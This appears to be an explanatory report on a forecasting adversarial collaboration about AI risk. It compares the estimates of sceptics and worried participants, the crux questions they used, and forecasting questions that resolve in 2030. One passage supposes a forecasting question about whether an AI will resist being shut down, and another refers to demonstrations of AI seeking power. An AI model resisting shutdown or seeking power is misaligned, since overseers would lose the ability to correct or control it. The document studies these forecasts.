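Registering forecasts in advance prevents people from rewriting them once the outcome is known, as the mathematics question shows. The sceptics in this group gave AI twice the chance of solving novel mathematics problems that the worried forecasters did, although believers now cite the proofs of 2026 as evidence that worried people understood AI better. If the proofs fit the question's exact wording, they favour the sceptics two to one, but both sides had already said that such a result would barely affect their estimates of the risk. These were ten-minute forecasts by 22 people, so they prove little about sceptics in general.

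By the end of the project the medians had moved only to 0.12% and 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed the change to governments and the public starting to take AI risk seriously, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Small changes of mind are common in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

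### Why the best questions explained so little

Arithmetic explains part of the result. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%. A confident sceptic must therefore expect to stay confident, so even their best crux will always look weak in advance. The organisers also asked about each question separately, and several surprises together might move people much further than any one alone.

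The rest seems to come from where the groups disagreed. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median worried participant). But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, not far below the worried group's 40%. Questions that end in 2030 can't provide much evidence about a dispute over what happens between 2045 and 2450.

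People also need some shared theory before they can agree on a test. The worried group found questions about alignment research most informative; for the sceptics, it was questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long theoretical arguments. The worried group reasoned from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. These background views affect which events look relevant and can even affect what people take a "yes" to mean. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless program that technically meets the wording.

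Looking for common ground can make this worse. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, notes that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. A theory that the experiment doesn't directly address may also need extra assumptions to yield a prediction, which its supporters then hold with little confidence. Both sides of the AI debate can easily forecast economic growth and benchmark scores, perhaps because neither side's view of extinction depends on them.

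AI systems might eventually provide inexpensive, neutral forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and these matter because a crux is useful only if someone can say how the risk would change if the answer were yes.

### The questions due in 2030

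Most of the collaboration's questions and the next large group from the XPT resolve in 2030. The institute lists XPT questions on American spending on computing research, employment in rich countries, global temperature, the price of hydrogen and the use of nuclear weapons. Some of the XPT questions can't show whether superforecasters or experts were more accurate, because the two groups gave similar forecasts. For example, both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

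The question about AGI separates them better. The question is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Naming one judge avoids an argument over definitions, which is a real risk because a colleague of Sempere's knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". But it also makes the result depend on Bostrom's standards and his willingness to say that AGI exists.

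If Bostrom affirms it, the evidence will favour the experts nine to one. If he doesn't, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 0.99 / 0.91, or less than 1.1 to one. Either result would bear mainly on timelines, not on what happens afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much, if at all, people should trust the side that proves right about 2030 on claims about 2100.
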